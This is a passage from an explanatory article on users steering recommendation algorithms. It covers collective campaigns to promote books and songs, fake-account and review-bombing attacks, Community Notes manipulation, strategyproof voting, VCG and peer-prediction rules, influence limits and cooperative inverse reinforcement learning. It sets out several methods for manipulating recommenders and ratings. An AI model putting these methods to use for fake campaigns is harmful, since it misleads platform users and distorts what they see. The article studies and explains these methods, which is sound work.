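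Deleting the records should be more convincing. In the YouTube audit, Liu and colleagues had some accounts delete watched videos from their history one at a time. This cut recommendations on the unwanted topic by 77% on average. Three of the topics almost disappeared, but antitheism fell only from 32% to 24% of the homepage. Each homepage percentage comes from just 50 recommendations, so the difference between topics may be due to chance. About half of the people surveyed knew they could delete videos from their history.

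The law can penalize platforms for breaking promises to users, but only if the promises are specific enough to check. A regulator could check a promise that private listening "won't affect" recommendations, but would struggle to enforce a promise that it will have "less impact". The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling.

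Outside audits could check the rest. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers behind the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that users are ultimately at the company's mercy over what they see. His team's copying method could test a private mode. Researchers would give three accounts the same history, have one watch cat videos normally, one watch them in private mode and one watch none, and then compare the feeds. If private mode worked as promised, the account that used it would get a feed like that of the account that watched no cat videos. Neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a private mode or a full reset. Any such test would need repeating, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that audit results go out of date quickly.

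## What happens when users act to change other people's feeds?

Private modes and "Not interested" buttons give people more say over their own feeds, but some people also want to influence what others see. A reader might add a little-known author's book to their shelf to help strangers discover it, and a group with a grudge might give a book one star to keep it out of other people's recommendations. Both tactics can work because collaborative filtering predicts each person's tastes partly from other people's behaviour. In the cat-video example, one viewer's insincere skip slightly lowered the platform's estimate of a second viewer's interest. A group acting together can change such estimates much more.

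*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* surveyed 100 Americans, 32 of whom had tried to influence other people's feeds. Twenty had engaged with content to spread it and 20 had avoided content to limit its spread, so eight had done both. Most of those who engaged wanted to promote people or sources they liked or supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Eight of the 20 who avoided content wanted to limit material they considered harmful.

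### How a platform loses a minority's tastes

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, who ran the survey, also model what such efforts can achieve. Their model has three tables of ratings, each with a row for every user and a column for every item. The true table records how much each user would enjoy each item. The revealed table records the ratings users actually give, which can be any kind of engagement. The estimated table is the platform's simplified version of the revealed one, and the platform recommends to each user the item with the highest estimate in their row.

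The platform can't show every item to everyone, so it has to simplify. It looks for a few patterns of taste that account for most of the ratings and describes each user as a mixture of them. The standard technique, singular value decomposition, gives each pattern a singular value, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The platform keeps patterns with a singular value above some limit α and discards the rest, which produces a low-rank approximation of the table.

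Suppose nine users rate item A at 1, four others rate item B at 1, and all other ratings are 0. Each group's singular value is the square root of its size, so the values are 3 and 2. If α is 2.1, the platform keeps the first pattern and discards the second. Its estimates for the four users who like B are then 0 for every item, so it falls back on the most popular item and recommends A, which they don't like.

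B's fans were completely honest, whereas the minority in Haupt and colleagues' model hid some of their tastes. Fedorova and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the two groups like entirely different items and α lies between the minority's largest singular value and the majority's smallest. Every majority user then gets a favourite item, and every minority user gets an item worth 0 to them.

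### Helping without overdoing it

Now suppose three of A's fans also rate B at 0.9, although they have no interest in it. The second singular value rises to 2.17, which is above the limit, so the platform keeps both patterns. Its estimates then match the revealed ratings exactly. B's fans get B, and the three helpers still get A because they rated it higher.

The table shows that more helpers are not always better. Its last column adds up people's true enjoyment, counting 1 for each person who gets their favourite.

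| Helpers among A's nine fans | Second singular value | A's fans get | B's fans get | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | A | A | 9 |
| 1 | 2.15 | A | B | 13 |
| 3 | 2.17 | A | B | 13 |
| 5 | 2.00 | A | A | 9 |
| 7 | 1.74 | B | B | 4 |
| 9 | 1.40 | B | B | 4 |

One to four helpers are enough to rescue B. With five or six, so many of A's fans also seem to like B that the platform no longer distinguishes two groups. It keeps a single pattern, "likes both", and recommends A to everyone. With seven or more, B's ratings outweigh A's within that pattern, so the platform recommends B to everyone, including the helpers, who prefer A.

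Fedorova and colleagues give conditions that guarantee success when the target item's fans like nothing else. The helpers' rating η must be lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite, and α must be above the minority's largest singular value but satisfy

α < √( min(σ², η²h + s²) − η × √n × V )

Here h is the number of helpers, s² is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans, σ is the majority's smallest singular value, n is the number of mainstream items, and V is the highest total rating the helpers give to any one mainstream item. The last term is a penalty for helpers who resemble one another.

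These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With three helpers, the right-hand side is √(6.43 − 2.7), or 1.93, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result, even though it occurs. The theorem never gives a guarantee when all the helpers share a favourite, because the penalty then outweighs anything they add. But if there are four mainstream items with nine fans each, and one fan of each item helps B, the right-hand side is √(7.24 − 1.8), or 2.33, and the guarantee holds. A campaign is therefore safer if it recruits people with varied tastes.

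Even a successful campaign helps only the fans of the item it targets, and other minority users still get popular items they don't want. The helpers also need some idea of the platform's limit and of other people's ratings. The paper gives an algorithm for choosing η and shows that it tolerates small errors in this information.

### Why the platform might not mind

These campaigns can benefit a platform, even though they are often protests against it. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, it gains whenever its users do, so three helpers raise its payoff from 9 to 13.

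Fedorova and colleagues also consider a platform that wants engagement, which they define as the sum of all revealed ratings. The sum is 13 when every user is honest, and three helpers add 2.7. Helpers increase engagement by definition, because a higher rating always raises the sum. Nine helpers would raise it to 21.1, the highest total in the example, while leaving nine of the 13 users with an item they don't like. A real platform would presumably lose engagement once those users grew bored, but in this model engagement doesn't depend on what the platform recommends.

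### A campaign for ten authors

Readers on TikTok have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. Fedorova and colleagues simulated a similar campaign with records from Goodreads, a site where people shelve, rate and review books. They fine-tuned a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users. Given a user's earlier interactions with young-adult books, the model had to pick which two of four books from 2015 the user had shelved.

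The model got at least one book right for 98.8% of 21,310 other users, compared with 83% for random guessing. It did much worse when the choices included a book by one of ten less popular authors alongside books by popular ones. In the 149 cases across the ten authors where a test user had shelved the less popular author's book, the model picked it only 47 times (32%). Random guessing would have picked it half the time.

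The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of the users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books also shelved one of the ten target books and interacted with an older book by at least one of the target authors. After training on these records, the model picked the target book in 145 of the 149 cases. When each of these users interacted with books by seven of the target authors instead of one, the model picked the target book in 142 cases. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

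The improvement is large, but it took four-fifths of mainstream readers, more than any real movement is likely to recruit. The researchers expect that fewer would be enough, but they did not test this because retraining the models takes a lot of compute. The accuracy figure is also a weak check for side effects. The two wrong options were random, so they probably seldom included a target book, and the test would show little about whether the model had started recommending these books to readers who didn't want them.

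### How few people does it take?

Other research suggests that much smaller groups can succeed. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) introduced a general theory of how people can steer a learning algorithm by coordinating changes to their own data. A group making up a fraction α of the population (a different α from the platform's limit above) agrees on a strategy, and the company trains on the mixture of altered and unaltered data. The critical mass is the smallest α at which the group achieves a given success rate.

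One strategy is to plant a signal. Freelancers might all add the same unusual formatting to their résumés and label themselves as skilled in some area, so that the algorithm learns to associate the two. Against a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data, their success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

where ξ is how common the signal is among ordinary people, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the ordinary data favour some other label. If one résumé in 1,000 already has the formatting, a group of about 1% is enough for 90% success, even when Δ is 1. If one in 100,000 has it, 0.01% is enough.

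Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. Participants achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than 100 résumés when they could change both the text and the skill labels, and a few hundred when they could change only the text. Better-trained models were easier to steer because they learned the planted association more reliably.

Those freelancers benefit by putting the signal in their own résumés. Music fans who want strangers to hear a song can't edit the strangers' playlists, but Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, found that fans can still get the song recommended to them. The researchers took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to recommend the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on Spotify users' playlists. In the simulation, each fan inserts one new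 song into one playlist and changes nothing else.

Where fans place the song in a playlist strongly affects how often the model recommends it. One strategy is to put it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half the tracks in the data appear only once, so the model has very little other data on what should follow them. When fans did this in about 200 playlists, or 0.02% of the total, the model recommended the song for about 0.46% of other playlists, 23 times the fans' share. Placing the song at random in the same number of playlists had no effect. With about 2,000 playlists, the model recommended the song at four times the fans' share after random placement and 11 times after careful placement.

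Fans would have to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from public stream counts. Using these estimates, a group with 1% of playlists got over 85% of the benefit of perfect information. The campaigns did little harm to other recommendations, and the losses affected artists at every level of popularity. The promoted song was new and the data included no reactions to it, so the study can't show whether listeners would have enjoyed it.

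If many artists' fans did this at once, they would compete for the same recommendation slots. Most of the theory assumes a single group, but *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) is an early study of several groups acting on one classifier.

### The same methods in other hands

One person with 200 fake accounts could also run a campaign that needs only 200 playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that someone who controls many playlists could use the same strategies for private gain, and that stars could use them to become even more dominant.

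Ratings are open to similar abuse. Google (2018) described "5-star attacks", which raise an app's average rating in its Play store, and "1-star attacks", which lower it. When a crowd organises a 1-star attack, people call it brigading or review bombing.

A single dishonest reviewer can distort ratings where honest reviews are scarce. One five-star rating gives an unreviewed book an average of 5, but raises the average of a book with ten two-star ratings only to 2.3. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site where people tend to look at highly rated items, so an early false rating also affects which items get more reviews. An attacker did more damage with two ratings, praising the worst item and panning the best, than by rating many items dishonestly, because rating everything partly evened out the differences in visibility that the attack relied on.

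Crude attacks on recommenders can need far more accounts. In the simulations in *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026), fake profiles that rated only the film they were promoting had almost no effect on ordinary users' recommendations at any scale tested. Profiles that also rated popular films had essentially no effect at injection rates up to 15%, but at 25% they raised the promoted film's share of ordinary users' recommendation slots by about 3.5 percentage points. The ranking method mattered more, and when the recommender promoted whatever was popular, coordinated accounts gained 47 points in a test with music data.

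Attackers can also suppress content. Community Notes, on X, lets volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It uses a method related to the low-rank method to separate how helpful a note is from how well it matches the rater's politics, and publishes notes that people with different views find helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the system's published code on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they recognised as helpful, the system published none of the helpful notes.

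X's code has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, and it worked while bad raters were few. Above about 12%, they shifted the consensus enough to pass as normal. These simulated raters didn't coordinate, so a search for coordinated accounts would have found nothing. (The system was far from perfect without them: with only honest raters, it still failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in all the realistic conditions tested.)

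### Can a platform tell protest from attack?

In 2021 the trading app Robinhood stopped its customers from buying shares in GameStop, and its rating on Google Play fell overnight from about four stars to one. Gizmodo's *Google Deletes 100,000 Negative Reviews of Robinhood App From Angry Users* reports that Google deleted at least 100,000 negative reviews, citing its rules against "coordinated or inorganic reviews". Gizmodo asked how the reviews could be inorganic when customers had good reason to be upset, and Google stopped replying. Robitzki reported for Futurism that when the rating later fell to one star again, Google left the reviews up.

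Google's rule treats coordination as a sign of bad faith. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) argues that coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate. Activists can coordinate under their own names, and a person acting alone can deceive people with a fake account. Researchers have become good at detecting coordination, but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic or harmful.

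In the nine-and-four example, nine real people with good intentions leave most users worse off, while a fake account can help some users and do no harm. If someone opens one fake account that rates only B, B appears to have five fans. Its singular value rises to √5, or 2.24, and B's four real fans get what they want.

Detectors that look for odd behaviour would struggle with such cases. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) screens accounts by their behaviour, then has a language model check suspicious ones for consistency using item titles and descriptions. A thriller reader who shelves a poetry collection to help its author might well look inconsistent too. Coordination is also becoming weaker evidence that people are behind a campaign. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the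 patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control.

Goodreads mostly avoids judging motives. Its rules ban attempts to "artificially deflate or inflate" a book's rating, Publishers Weekly reported in 2023. Taken literally, this ban covers readers who give five stars to a book they haven't read to help a marginalised author. When Goodreads detects unusual activity, it can suspend ratings for everyone. It did this for J.D. Vance's memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* after Donald Trump chose Vance as his running mate, according to 404 Media's *Dunking on J.D. Vance’s ‘Hillbilly Elegy’ Is ‘Unusual Behavior,’ Goodreads Says*.

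Suspending ratings works best for famous books, which attract sudden surges of reviews. The publishing expert Jane Friedman told KPBS (2023) that this approach would never catch low-level review bombing, "because it's too small". If Fujisaki and Yang's simulation is right, those small attacks do the most damage, because a new author has few honest reviews to dilute them.

Goodreads has since added a check that doesn't depend on volume. Since January 2026, people who rate a book before publication have had to confirm that they have read it and state where they got it, according to For Reading Addicts' *Will Goodreads’ new checks stop ‘review bombing’?* (2026). People can lie, but these are questions of fact, whereas deciding whether a review is valid or part of a bombing campaign is a "highly-subjective and manual task", according to Coronado-Blázquez's *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing"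 in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024).

A platform could also judge a campaign by its results instead of its users' motives. If a campaign boosts a song, the platform could play it to a few hundred listeners who took no part and see whether they finish it. In the example, this would distinguish the three helpers, who get B to people who like it, from the nine, who impose it on people who don't. The test is less useful against campaigns to bury something, because the platform would have to keep showing people an item that it would otherwise hide because of its ratings.

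## Can a platform make honest reporting the best strategy?

Some of a platform's decisions apply to all its users. A forum needs one rule for how far to push rude posts down the page, and a video site needs one chart of the week's best videos. Users who want different results can't all have their way, so each has a reason to exaggerate. Promising to ignore feedback can work for a single user's feed, but not for a shared decision, where the platform asks people for their views in order to act on them. The platform instead needs a strategyproof rule, under which no one can gain by misreporting their preferences.

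### Why exaggerating doesn't move a median

Suppose five members of a forum report how strongly it should demote rude posts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the forum uses the mean, honest reports give a setting of 5. The member who wants 8 can report 10 instead and raise the setting to 5.4.

If the forum uses the median, honest reports also give 5, but the middle report is still 5 if the last member reports 9 or 10 instead of 8. She could move the median by reporting less than 5, but that would take it further from 8. The other members can't move the median closer to the setting they want either, and the member at 5 already has it.

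Using the mean can mislead the forum about what its members want, even when it gives a sensible setting. If all five members are strategic, they end up reporting 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean is 5 again, but the forum would conclude from the reports that its members are deeply divided.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older result that explains the difference. Under a strategyproof rule, other people's reports fix a menu of possible outcomes, and each person gets their favourite from their menu. When the others report 2, 4, 5 and 6, the last member's menu under the median runs from 4 to 5, and her honest report gets her 5, the outcome she likes best on it. Under the mean, her menu runs from 3.4 to 5.4, but her honest report still gets her 5 when she would prefer 5.4.

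The median is strategyproof only if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like a setting less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Suppose the last member prefers 4 to 5 because she thinks a moderate rule is worse than a weak one. She can then get 4 by reporting 0.

Fake accounts also defeat the median. If the last member opens two extra accounts that report 8, the median rises to 6, and with four extra accounts it rises to 8. The median is also too coarse for some jobs. On a five-star scale, thousands of books could have a median of 4, so a shop couldn't use it to rank them.

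### When there are more than two options

Most shared decisions don't fit on a single scale. Suppose the forum has to pin one of three posts, and members may rank the posts in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance either always follows the same person's wishes or only ever chooses between the same two options.

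The Borda count is a natural way to combine rankings, but it doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy. With three posts, it gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose three members rank the posts A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Post A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two B supporters pretend to like A least, A falls to 6 and B wins. If A's supporters retaliate by ranking B last, A wins again with 6 points, but C, which everyone likes least, comes second with 5.

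Platforms can use a Borda count without choosing to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews evidence that common methods for training AI models on people's pairwise comparisons amount to one.

One way around the theorem is random dictatorship, in which the platform picks a member at random and follows that member's report. Nobody can gain by lying, because a report matters only when it decides the result. But the result is often far from what most people want. In the example with five ideal settings, the average distance from a member's ideal is 1.6 points for the median and 2.24 points for a randomly chosen member's ideal.

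A platform can also split the decision into yes-or-no votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that voting separately on each choice is strategyproof if each person's overall satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction with each choice. That is often untrue of recommendations. Someone who wants one of two similar cat videos on the front page, but not both, would want to know how the other vote was going before deciding. Separate votes also ignore how much people care, so a majority with a mild preference always outvotes a minority with a strong one.

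### What honesty costs

Strategyproof rules can produce much worse results than a platform could get if everyone were honest. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) measure this loss for language models. In the training they study, people compare a model's possible answers, and an algorithm uses the comparisons to find the behaviour that gives those people the most total value.

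One of their examples also applies to a home screen that two people share. One cares only about music and the other only about news. A half-and-half screen is worth 0.5 to each of them. A screen with more music and no news is worth 0.75 to the music fan and nothing to the news fan. If both are honest, the algorithm picks the half-and-half screen because it has the higher total, 1. If the music fan claims to dislike news as much as they like music, the half-and-half screen's apparent total falls to 0.5, and the algorithm picks the music screen, whose total is still 0.75.

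Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic person can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad, and that any strategyproof method for k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case. With 100 people, a gap about this large could arise if each person's favourite option is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following one person's wishes would then bring a total of 1, while the compromise would bring 99.

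This is a worst case, and they get a much better result by adding assumptions. Their method estimates what each person values, takes the median separately for each feature of the output, and allows cautiously for estimation errors. People can still gain a little by lying, but they can gain less as each person answers more questions.

Those assumptions don't suit most feeds. The method must adjust every feature independently, but in a feed with ten slots, more music means less of something else. The result that the method approaches the best possible total as more people take part also relies on the median being close to the mean. Suppose 60% of users like prank videos slightly, at +0.1, and 40% hate them, at −1. The mean is −0.34, but the median is +0.1, so the platform would show more pranks however many people it asked.

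### Charging people for their effect on others

If people can pay, a rule can account for how much they care without rewarding exaggeration. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value, then charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else.

Suppose Ann would pay $5 for the forum to pin post X, while Ben would pay $3 and Cleo $4 for it to pin post Y. Post Y wins by $7 to $5. Without Ben, X would have won, and Ann and Cleo would have got $5 of value between them instead of $4, so Ben pays $1. Without Cleo, X would also have won, and Ann and Ben would have got $5 instead of $3, so Cleo pays $2. Ann didn't change the result, so she pays nothing. She could make X win by claiming it was worth $10 to her, but she would then pay $7 for something worth $5 to her.

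People often can't put a price on what they want, so Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine VCG with learning from comparisons. In their main application, an electricity grid needs households to change when they use power, and each household has a private cost of doing so. The planner asks each household K questions of the form "would you prefer this change or that one?" and chooses the questions that reveal the most. It estimates the households' costs from their answers and picks the plan with the lowest estimated total cost. It then pays each household

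payment to i = (lowest estimated cost to the others if i took no part) − (their estimated cost under the chosen plan)

(The printed formula allows plans that put the whole burden on i in the first term, but the guarantee that honest households don't lose requires leaving i out.)

They prove that, with high probability, no household can gain more than a small amount ε by giving false answers, and no honest household loses more than ε. The bound on ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. In a simulation with 1,000 questions per household, a household that overstated its costs gained at most 0.03, compared with up to 0.22 under a rule that paid households their estimated costs.

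No people took part in the simulation, and few would answer 1,000 questions. The payments can also be expensive. Suppose two households have to cut 10 kWh between them, and cutting x kWh costs one household 0.1x² dollars and the other 0.4x² dollars. The cheapest plan costs them $8 in total, but the planner pays them $42 under the rule. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments generally don't balance and can lose the planner money.

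A social media company is unlikely to charge its users for their likes. It could use points instead of money, but people would care about the charges only if they could spend the points on something they wanted. Users could also avoid the charges by opening extra accounts. If Ann opens a second account and each account claims that X is worth $8, X wins by 16 to 7. Removing either account would still leave X ahead by 8 to 7, so neither account pays anything.

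### Scoring reports against other people's

Platforms could instead reward people for honest ratings, but they can't look up whether someone enjoyed a film. They could reward agreement with other raters, but this discourages unusual opinions. A buyer who has a bad experience with a popular seller still expects the next buyer to be happy, and so is more likely to be rewarded for reporting a good experience.

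Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction to fix this. The platform uses one person's report to forecast another's, and scores the first person on how accurate the forecast is. The person only reports their experience, and the platform does the calculations.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. After a report of a good experience, the platform forecasts a 71% chance that the next buyer will report a good experience. After a report of a bad experience, that forecast is 54%. The score is the logarithm of the probability the platform gave to what the next buyer actually reports.

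A buyer who had a bad experience therefore believes there is a 54% chance that the next report will be good. Their expected score is

honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty is better, even though a good report is still the more likely one. (The platform can add a constant to make the scores positive.)

This works only if other people are honest. If everyone always reports a good experience, each person scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. Nobody can gain by being the only honest person, so always reporting a good experience is also an equilibrium, even though the reports contain no information. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to choose the scoring rule so that the honest equilibrium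 gives higher scores than any other.

Recommenders also have to deal with differences in taste. In the basic model, ratings differ because of chance, not because one person likes punk and another hates it. Miller and colleagues discuss adjustments for differing tastes, and a platform could compare each person only with similar users. But it would have to identify those users from feedback that people may already be distorting. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, also object that most guarantees treat an experience as simply good or bad, when people notice much more than that and have to decide what counts as good.

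*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) presents a scoring method for questions with no correct answer. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. If people expect 10% of listeners to like a noise record and 20% report liking it, "I like it" scores well even though most people disagree. To use this method, a platform would have to collect predictions as well as opinions, which is a lot to ask of someone browsing songs.

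The rewards would also have to outweigh whatever people gain by steering their recommendations. In the product example, a rater loses less than 0.1 points by lying. If someone valued the better recommendations they got from a false rating at 1 point, the platform would have to make the scores about 15 times larger. Miller and colleagues note that people on some sites work for status or privileges instead of money, such as "karma" points on the news site Slashdot. So large enough rewards may be possible where people care about their standing, but it is harder to see how they would work for viewing time on TikTok.

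### What people do when a rule pays them to be honest

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) presents the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism, with more than 3,000 people. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and reported a kind to a clown, who paid players according to how their reports compared with the others'. Under one payment rule in the paper, players earn an average of $0.91 if everyone is honest, and $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone always names the same candy.

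Most players ended up lying together when it paid more than honesty. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage this, players stopped coordinating but didn't become honest. Most people who played without peer prediction were consistently truthful. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty is no harder than strategic behaviour.

Coordinating was probably easier in this game than it would be on a large platform, because players stayed in the same small group and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. They also had no reason to care what the clown believed, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if, like the cat-lover, they already had something to gain by misreporting. Gao and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a survey used Prelec's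 method.

People can also misunderstand a rule that rewards honesty. Economists have found that explaining the incentives made false reports more common under one widely used method of paying people for honest forecasts.

The median is less affected by this kind of mistake. If the forum member who wants 8 reports 10 out of habit, the setting is still 5. Her report would be misleading only if the forum also used it to learn what she wanted.

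### Limiting each account's influence

A platform can also accept that some people will lie, and limit the damage they do. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarise the influence limiter, an algorithm from 2007 that records how much each rater has helped or harmed the predictions for a particular user.

Suppose a stranger gives a film five stars, and the system raises its prediction of Maya's rating. When Maya rates the film, the system checks whether the stranger's rating made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the stranger's influence on the next film so that the total harm from their ratings can never exceed the total help by more than c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate from them. If n is 1,000 and c is 1, each new account can do at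 most 0.001 of damage until its ratings improve predictions.

This protection requires the system to discard much of the information in honest newcomers' ratings. The amount it discards from each rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, so protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand roughly doubles that amount. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must discard about as much in the worst case. If an attacker could create unlimited accounts, a safe system would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

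A rater who wants the most influence does best by being honest. But someone who wants to promote one book could rate fifty others honestly to gain influence, then use it by rating that book dishonestly. The method also relies on Maya's own ratings. If she tries to steer her recommendations by giving low ratings to films she likes, people who rated those films honestly lose influence over her feed. When everyone sees the same chart, the system has to judge raters by how well they predict the whole audience's ratings, so people with minority tastes may never gain much influence.

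The volunteer project Tournesol runs a working site that limits contributors' influence. Contributors compare pairs of YouTube videos and report which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how the site combines their answers. Contributors gain trust by confirming an email address from an organisation where it is hard to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization. They can also vouch for others, but if someone with full trust vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, those accounts' combined weight is less than 0.8 of a trusted person's. If the fake accounts also vouch for one another, the total is still at most four times the trust of the person who vouched for them.

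Untrusted accounts can influence a video's score, but only up to a shared limit. If 20 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, all the untrusted accounts together add at most four votes, however many there are. One full vote can move the score by no more than about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. New videos have less protection, since untrusted accounts could raise a video's score to about 20 if no trusted person had rated it.

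Limiting how much people can distort a score doesn't make honesty their best strategy. An earlier paper, *Tournesol* (2021), aimed for approximate strategyproofness as well as resistance to a hostile minority. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) introduced a method that the site later adapted to put contributors' scores on a common scale, but the paper leaves strategyproofness to future work. By September 2024, more than 10,000 people had used the new system to compare over 35,000 videos. Hoang and colleagues used simulated users to test its resistance to attack, but did not test whether contributors answered honestly. They report that several active contributors thought it interpreted their answers better than before.

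## Does letting users instruct the algorithm directly work?

The Blink-182 fan gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk and the music player offered no way to ask for it. Since December 2025, Instagram, Threads and Facebook have introduced controls that let people type such requests. If the controls work, a user who wants more punk can ask for it, and likes can again indicate which songs people enjoy.

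### Teaching a machine that shares your goal

The theory is about a decade older than these products. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a standard method that infers what a person values from their actions, assuming that each action is the best one in its own right, as it would be for a naive user. The paper replaces this method with a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on a number θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it down by watching her. The game doesn't require the human to teach, but she gains by teaching well because the robot will act for her later.

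In their example, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that she acts naively:

- If she makes two staples, she gets 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, makes 90 staples, and adds 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. The total is 46.92.
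- If she makes one of each, she gets 1. The robot infers that she values the two equally, makes 50 of each, and adds 50. The total is 51.

She gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. The same choice is worthwhile for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a naive person would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting naturally isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects people to act naturally. They tell designers to expect that experienced users will choose demonstrations that teach quickly.

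They also ran a simulation in which a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then continues alone from a random square. In a naive demonstration, the human steers the robot straight to the best square and keeps it there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. In a teaching demonstration, the human also takes it through other good areas. Across 500 random sets of preferences, robots did significantly better after teaching demonstrations. However, the "human" was a program that knew how the robot learned, and TikTok users know less about how the app learns from them.

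The robot in that simulation didn't take into account that the human was teaching it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve the full game, in which the robot does. In the paper's solutions to larger problems, the human teaches, the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching, and the human gets more value as a result.

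### Two ways to read five likes

In the office example, both kinds of robot would respond to one paperclip and one staple by making 50 of each. But when people exaggerate more, the result depends on whether the robot is designed to account for it.

The listener from earlier enjoys 60% of punk songs and 40% of pop songs, but she gives a like to all five punk songs and no pop songs to make her preference clear. Suppose the platform can also play jazz and already has her true enjoyment rate for it, 70%. For punk and pop, it starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

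A naive platform takes the five likes literally and estimates that she enjoys (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 86% of punk songs. It therefore plays punk, but she enjoys only 60% of what she hears. A cooperative platform accounts for the fact that people click "like" on every song in the genre they prefer, so it infers only that she prefers punk to pop. The better of two such genres has an average enjoyment rate of 67%, so the platform plays jazz instead.

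The cooperative platform can learn from the same likes that mislead the naive one, but it can also be wrong. It would move a listener to jazz even if she sincerely enjoyed almost every punk song, because her record of likes would look the same.

The right way to interpret the likes therefore depends on how many listeners exaggerate. A naive listener has only a 1 in 36 chance of liking all five punk songs and no pop songs, because few people's tastes are so clear-cut. For a listener who exaggerates, the chance is 1 in 2. Given those odds, the platform should play jazz unless more than about 79% of its listeners are naive.

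Typed requests avoid much of this guesswork. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming a human and a robot to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", but people and platforms already roughly agree on what "more punk" means. But the theory assumes that the human and the robot want the same thing, and a platform that earns money from viewing time may not want what its users want.

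### What the platforms offer

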